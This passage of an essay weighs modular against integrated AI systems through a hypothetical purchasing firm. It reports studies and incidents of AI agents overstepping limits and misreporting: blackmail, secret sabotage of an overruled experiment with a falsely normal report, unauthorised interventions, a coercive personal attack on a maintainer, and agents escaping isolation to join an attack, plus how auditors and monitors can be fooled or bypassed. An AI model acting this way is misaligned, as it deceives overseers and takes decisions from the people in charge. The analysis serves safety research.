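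Modular design could still help with this particular scenario. To blackmail an engineer, a model needs to know a secret and have a way to send a threat. If the message writer sees only orders and suppliers' replies, it is unlikely to learn about the affair. If the firm gives it access to the whole company mailbox so that it can write better letters, that protection disappears.

### Sabotage, open and secret

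*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one simulation, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company, and the team had overruled its objection to an experiment. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model classified the results.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised intervention |
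|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All 12 models | 12 of 240 | 88 of 240 |

In one case, Gemini acted secretly because it reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would notice and probably restart it. It made the experiment ineffective, reported a normal run, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had assumed a model that didn't know its answers were driving an agent, but Gemini's instructions described its role in the project, and it learned about the dispute by reading the team's messages.

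Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. They searched for failures and refined this scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, although secret sabotage was only slightly more common in those runs (seven of 12) than in the others (four of eight). The rates are also imprecise. By the researchers' error-bar method, a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

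The open interventions are a milder case of influence-seeking. Those models told the team what they had done, and many people might share their objection to the experiment. But the models still took a decision away from the people in charge of it.

In a different simulation, GPT-5.5 erred both by complying too much and by acting against instructions. In one run, it helped a company founder mislead his investors about a payment to himself, and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another, it warned the investors after he told it to stop taking actions. A general model acting as the purchasing firm's auditor might likewise approve too much or start making the firm's decisions itself.

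At least one case has also occurred outside a laboratory. According to Lynch and colleagues, a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### When the auditor shares the planner's weights

A firm that worries about its planner will probably rely on its auditor, but the two may be copies of one model. Suppose the planner would propose a harmful contract on 5% of orders, and the auditor would approve one on 5% of orders. The correlation *r* between their errors determines how often both fail on the same order.

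```
both fail  =  p x p  +  r x p x (1 - p),    with p = 0.05
```

| Correlation between errors | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% of orders |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 5% |

With independent errors, the auditor stops 19 out of 20 harmful contracts. With a correlation of 0.9, it stops about one in ten.

Requiring ten copies to agree has the same weakness. Suppose that on 4% of orders something in the records leads every copy to recommend a harmful contract, and that on the other orders each copy independently makes this mistake about 1% of the time. A single copy then errs on about 5% of orders, and all ten err together on about 4%, because requiring agreement filters out the random mistakes but not the shared ones.

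As with the critics in an open agency, giving the auditor a different task should lower the correlation. Using another developer's model may also help, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, the five models whose rates Fortune reported all chose blackmail at least 79% of the time, so switching among them would have made little difference. In 2026, almost all the secret sabotage came from one model. But both results measure only whether a model misbehaves, and a model that would never sabotage an experiment might still fail as an auditor by overlooking another model's sabotage.

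Shared models can also link firms that have no contact with each other. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) warns that agents built on the same foundation model could create unstable feedback loops. For example, if every purchasing firm's planner reacted to the same rumoured shortage by ordering early, their orders could cause the shortage, and the planners might then order even more.

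### Many copies at once

A behaviour too rare to appear in tests of one agent can become likely in a large group. If one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised joint activity, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.5% among five agents and 70% among 1,200, assuming they act independently. Other agents may then join an activity they would never have started themselves.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an incident on this scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone.

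The incident shows that trained general-purpose agents can coordinate even when people have tried to keep them apart. It does not test systems of narrow components. A forecaster that returns only a table of expected sales could not have looked for other agents or understood an invitation to join them. The firm's planner and message writer are more like the agents in the incident, especially if they have tools and can run for a long time.

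We also can't tell from the incident how much the group changed each agent's behaviour, because there was no controlled comparison with the same agents working alone. The workflow experiment by Shao and colleagues comes somewhat closer to such a comparison. The model refused far fewer harmful coding requests after an optimiser had rearranged the steps around it, but the experiment tested refusals, not attempts to gain control.

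For the purchasing firm, researchers could compare one copy of a model doing the whole job with several copies sharing it, keeping the total information and permissions the same. A third arrangement would use models from different developers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unauthorised actions from 5% to 10%, the researchers would need about 430 runs of each arrangement. They should also run the divided system with its interfaces removed, so that every copy can see and do everything. If unauthorised actions then became more common, the interfaces had been limiting them, even though every component was a general model.

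## Whether people keep understanding the system

Even if interfaces limit what general-purpose components do, someone has to notice when the limits stop working. Christiano expected that avoiding end-to-end optimisation would help because people would understand the reasoning that emerges and could therefore control it. A firm can lose this protection without changing its system, for example when the engineer who designed it leaves.

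### Suppressors under the same pressure

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". He argues that they work only while the suppressor has "some kind of epistemic advantage", meaning that it knows or understands something the influence-seeker can't get around. An influence-seeker that can outthink the suppressor will avoid detection and may even take over the suppressor. Once machine learning systems are more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the suppressor. If they use machine learning to do so, the suppressor will come from the same kind of search as the systems it watches, so it may seek influence too.

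In the purchasing firm, the suppressor is the auditor. The firm compares auditors by how many planted violations they catch, but people can only plant violations they already know about. Suppose it has two candidates:

| Auditor | Known violations caught | Unfamiliar violations caught | Caught overall, if half are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 60% | 77% |
| Second | 97% | 10% | 53.5% |

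The firm will install the second auditor because it can measure only the first column. This goes wrong even if neither auditor seeks influence. An auditor seeking influence could also pass if it let through only violations nobody had thought to plant.

One weakness in this argument is that an epistemic advantage can come from better access to information as well as from greater intelligence. A tax inspector with access to bank records can catch an accountant who is cleverer than she is. The firm's auditor can inspect everything the planner receives and sends, and can rerun the planner on an old order, while the planner has no access to the auditor's work. Modular design creates advantages of this kind at every interface between modules.

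Part of the auditor can also stay simple enough to produce without a search. A rule that blocks any contract longer than 30 days, for example, isn't under pressure to seek influence. But people can write such rules only if they understand what they are regulating, and several things may weaken that understanding.

### Do human-designed parts lose to learned ones?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo replied to Drexler that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

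Ngo accepts that advanced AI may well be modular. He objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, the modules' roles and interfaces, because he expects this to make systems very uncompetitive. Many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his post, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. He also thinks people aren't clever enough to know which internal structures are best, so training should find better ones. Drexler can't simply drop the requirement, because each lobe of the human brain would then count as a service.

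Automated driving has tested this objection for years. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) says that modular designs are easier to interpret, but that errors in early components pass to later ones. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) adds that nobody can write rules for every rare situation on the road. A network trained end to end can, in principle, learn intermediate representations that suit the whole driving task.

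The results are more mixed than these arguments suggest. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that learned planners did best when they only had to match a human driver's recorded choices, but hand-written rules did better once the planner's own actions affected what happened next. However, the other simulated cars followed similar rules, which may have given the hand-written planner an unfair advantage.

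Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, ran a more direct test on UniAD, an end-to-end driving model. He kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. All of them used the same detected cars and road outlines and drove through 436 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. Each planner received a score from 0 to 100 that combines how much of the route the car completed with how safely and comfortably it drove.

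| Driving system | Score |
|---|---|
| UniAD with its learned planner | 32.0 |
| UniAD with a textbook planner, average of sixteen | 33.5 |
| UniAD with the best textbook planner | 41.8 |
| WA-JEPA, a newer learned model | 44.9 |

Nine of the textbook planners beat the learned one and seven did worse. The best planner first searched for a path the car could physically drive, then optimised the car's speed and steering along it. This planner gained most when other cars were standing still or approaching, and nothing when they steered at the test car, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the turn.

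A hand-written planner can therefore still compete, at least with an older learned one. But the textbook planners depended on perception from UniAD, a model trained end-to-end. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places UniAD close to a hybrid, because its training also included separate goals for intermediate stages. Look could connect a new planner only because of those stages.

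### Workflows against trained agents

Ngo's objection also applies to workflows, in which people assign roles to several copies of a language model and fix the order of the steps. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy comes from this structure and how much from training in three workflows. In the evaluator loop, one copy answers a problem and another can send the answer back for revision. In voting, three copies answer and a fourth settles on a final answer. In the third, one copy makes a plan, three write solutions and another combines them.

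The table gives their results on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The last three rows are for workflows in which each type of role had its own trained weights.

| Arrangement | What the researchers trained | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Nothing | 25.9% |
| The three workflows | Nothing | 28.7% to 32.1% |
| One copy | That copy, by itself | 49.9% |
| Voting | All roles, on the final result | 50.9% |
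| Plan and workers | All roles, on the final result | 55.5% |
| Evaluator loop | All roles, on the final result | 57.6% |

The hand-designed structures added at most six percentage points to the untrained model's score, while training a single copy added 24. This fits Ngo's view, but it compares structure with training, and a firm can use both. Zeng and colleagues also put the individually trained copy into every role of the untrained workflows. For voting and for the plan with workers, this matched or beat training the roles together. Only the evaluator loop gained from joint training. They trained each arrangement once, on small models, so the smaller differences may be noise.

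The evaluator loop also shows how people can misunderstand a system even when every role in it has a name. The evaluator mostly learned to send back answers that had run out of space. The answering copy learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and to complete the others on a later turn. An engineer who assumed that the "evaluator" was judging the mathematics would have been wrong. But in the two larger models, a fixed rule that returned every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator, so someone who studied the system could have replaced the evaluator with a one-line rule that anyone can read.

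On software engineering, fixed workflows and agents that choose their own steps perform roughly equally well. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for a fixed workflow with two roles, one that repairs bugs and one that writes tests, each rewarded for its own task. The workflow solved 60.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. After further training, the same model solved 48.6% as an agent that chose its own steps. However, the workflow generated 40 repairs and 40 tests for every problem. With one of each, it solved 48.0%.

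Developers also report large gains from training agents end-to-end. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent whose score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through such training. The company says workflows need frequent manual updates as models or tools change. It didn't compare its agent with workflows built from several leading models, so the gain doesn't show that the agent would beat them.

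The benefit of dividing work among agents seems to depend mostly on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. Multiple agents performed up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, and up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

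The results of other comparisons also depend on the task. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a single agent beat a workflow by 48.0% to 40.5% on questions about long documents, but the workflow won by 39 points on a version of the tests that the researchers had made harder. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that workflows of small models averaged 89% on a navigation puzzle, compared with 10% for one attempt by a stronger model. An automated search found those workflows, so the result is better evidence for dividing the work than for having people decide how to divide it.

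The purchasing firm can easily divide the rating of forty suppliers among separate raters and should lose little by doing so, but planning a month of orders is harder to divide. The pressure to merge components will therefore probably be strongest around the planner, which is also the component people most need to understand.

Cost adds to the pressure. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that if every role uses the same model, one copy can play all the roles in a single conversation and do about as well for less money. It saves because it doesn't have to process shared material again for each role. If the planner, message writer and auditor all need the same file of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the comparison is:

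```
three separate copies:   3 x 10,000  =  30,000 tokens to process
one conversation:        1 x 10,000  =  10,000 tokens to process
```

But running all the roles in a single conversation removes the interfaces between them. The message writer can see the budget, and the auditor has seen the planner's arguments before it starts. People can still read every word, but the auditor no longer gives an independent opinion.

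### Messages that people cannot read

Text passed between components is easy to inspect, but one model has to compress its internal calculations into words, and the next has to build its own calculations from those words. Several research groups have tried to avoid this conversion. When a language model reads text, each of its layers stores two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses as it writes. *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines the KV cache as the whole collection of these keys and values. In a "latent" hand-off, one model passes this cache to the next instead of a written message.

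To get an idea of the scale, suppose the model processes a letter of 400 tokens. It has 36 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values for every token, each with 128 numbers.

```
36 layers x 8 x 2 x 128 numbers  =  73,728 numbers per token
400 tokens x 73,728              =  about 29 million numbers
```

The supplier rater's nightly grades carried at most 93 bits. The 29 million numbers in a cache contain much redundant information, so far fewer of them matter, but no auditor could read even a small fraction of them.

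The gain from latent hand-offs is still uncertain. *KVMARK* (2026) says that they consistently improve accuracy over text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming, without extra training. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which a latent channel matched text but never beat it, and an audit showing that a system's accuracy is not enough to determine how much the latent message contributed. The components may therefore appear to communicate while passing very little information to each other.

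The purchasing firm's auditor could no longer search the planner's instructions for a contract that neither side can cancel, because the instructions would contain no sentences. Even tampering would be hard to see. *KVMARK* addresses this problem with a watermark that breaks if anyone alters the cache. An intact watermark would show that the planner's message arrived unchanged, but it would not show what the message meant.

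*Draft-KV* (2026) offers a partial remedy by training models to produce latent messages from which another program can reconstruct text. However, the receiver may use information that the reconstruction leaves out. An engineer could test for this by sending the receiver only the reconstructed text and checking whether it behaves the same way.

For now, deployed systems of several agents coordinate only in natural language, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026). One reason is that text is the only form every model can use. Copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a learned way to translate between their caches, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. Buying an auditor from a different developer therefore gives a firm a reason to keep using text, besides any benefit from the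 auditor having different weaknesses.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Even if the purchasing firm keeps every message in plain text and every component simple, the rater's grades can be self-fulfilling, because well-graded suppliers get more orders and then give the firm priority. Each step in this loop is easy to understand and sounds harmless.

If two suppliers start with 52% and 48% of the orders, and the loop increases the logarithm of the odds between them by 15% a month, the first supplier's share grows like this:

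```
start:            ln(52/48)       =  0.080    first supplier has 52%
after 12 months:  0.080 x 1.15^12 =  0.43     first supplier has 61%
after 24 months:  0.080 x 1.15^24 =  2.29     first supplier has 91%
```

The small initial difference might be luck. After two years, the second supplier has lost most of its business, and the first has built its operation around one customer. The 15% doesn't appear in any component, because it depends on how suppliers respond to orders. An engineer could read all the code and prompts in an afternoon without finding it. To find it, she would have to simulate the firm and its suppliers together, or watch the shares change.

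Separate components do help her, because she can swap out the rater and see whether the shares still drift apart. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly. Five components form ten pairs, and 50 form 1,225. Narrow interfaces keep most of those pairs from interacting directly, although components can still affect each other through suppliers and shared records.

Kim and colleagues give some evidence that problems in one part of a system can become much larger elsewhere. In their experiments, agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold. A central coordinator that checked the agents' work reduced this to 4.4-fold. Even with the coordinator, an inspector who knows each agent's error rate doesn't yet know the system's.

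Readable code can also do something other than what the system's designers intended. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), a program learned to write Python workflows from tools that people had built. On three tasks, it ignored the tools and wrote scripts, some hundreds of steps long, that matched patterns in the text and searched for an answer. The scripts were ordinary code, but the description "a workflow that uses these tools" no longer fit them.

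Some systems no longer have a fixed set of roles. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* creates and directs its own sub-agents, with no roles or workflow set in advance. The company says this can be up to 4.5 times faster than using a single agent. Engineers can record what the sub-agents did, but they can't review the division of labour before the system starts.

The pursuit of efficiency may also remove people from the process, as Ngo and Carlsmith both expected. The purchasing firm might lay off a senior buyer who remembers what contracts looked like three years ago. Her salary is easy to measure, but the firm would notice the value of her memory only once the contracts began to drift.

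### Who pays for separable parts?

Firms also have selfish reasons to keep components separate, and the best documented is that it makes repair easier. UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 of Look's simulated runs. In 31 of those runs, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look could attribute the crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and he couldn't tell whether perception or planning was to blame. Swapping one component thus identified the cause of 17% of the crashes. That would be useful to an engineer, but an insurer dividing the cost between two manufacturers would want a much higher figure. Look suggests giving the planners the simulator's true object positions, which would help show whether perception or planning caused the remaining crashes.

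Liability can encourage or discourage building a system from separable parts. If the purchasing firm buys its rater and planner from different companies, each company will want an interface that lets it prove it wasn't at fault. But if one company sells the whole system as a single network, the injured party knows whom to sue without anyone looking inside. A legal rule would favour separable parts only if it rewarded the seller for explaining the failure.

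Certification gives a stronger reason in some industries. In aviation, software developers usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires them to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This is far easier with components that have known tasks than with a network whose weights all contribute to everything. Language-model workflows may allow something similar. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Such a proof could show that no order leaves the purchasing firm without passing through the auditor, but not that the auditor judges orders well.

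Separate parts can also make AI systems cheaper or easier to build. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* found fixed workflows more efficient to run than agents that decide each step as they go. Even Kimi K2.5 keeps some separation in training. Zeng and colleagues report that its developers froze the sub-agents because training everything together was unstable and made it unclear which part was responsible for a result. Freezing the sub-agents makes the rest of the system easier to train, but people may not understand the sub-agents any better.

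For a firm without a regulator, the choice may depend mainly on how often the system visibly fails. Suppose an integrated purchasing system earns £300,000 a year more than a modular one. Each serious fault costs £50,000 a week until engineers find it, which takes two weeks in the modular system and six in the integrated one.

```
extra cost of each fault in the integrated system:   4 x £50,000  =  £200,000

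2 faults a year:   £300,000 - £400,000  =  -£100,000    modular system wins
1 fault a year:    £300,000 - £200,000  =  +£100,000    integrated system wins
```

This reason to stay modular weakens as integrated systems become more reliable. It also applies only to failures that cost the firm money. If suppliers became dependent on the firm and accepted lower prices, its accounts would show a success, so it wouldn't pay engineers to find out which component had made them dependent. If suppliers could claim compensation, and the firm could avoid more than £100,000 a year in claims by finding and fixing that component, the modular system would be the better choice for the firm even with one fault a year.
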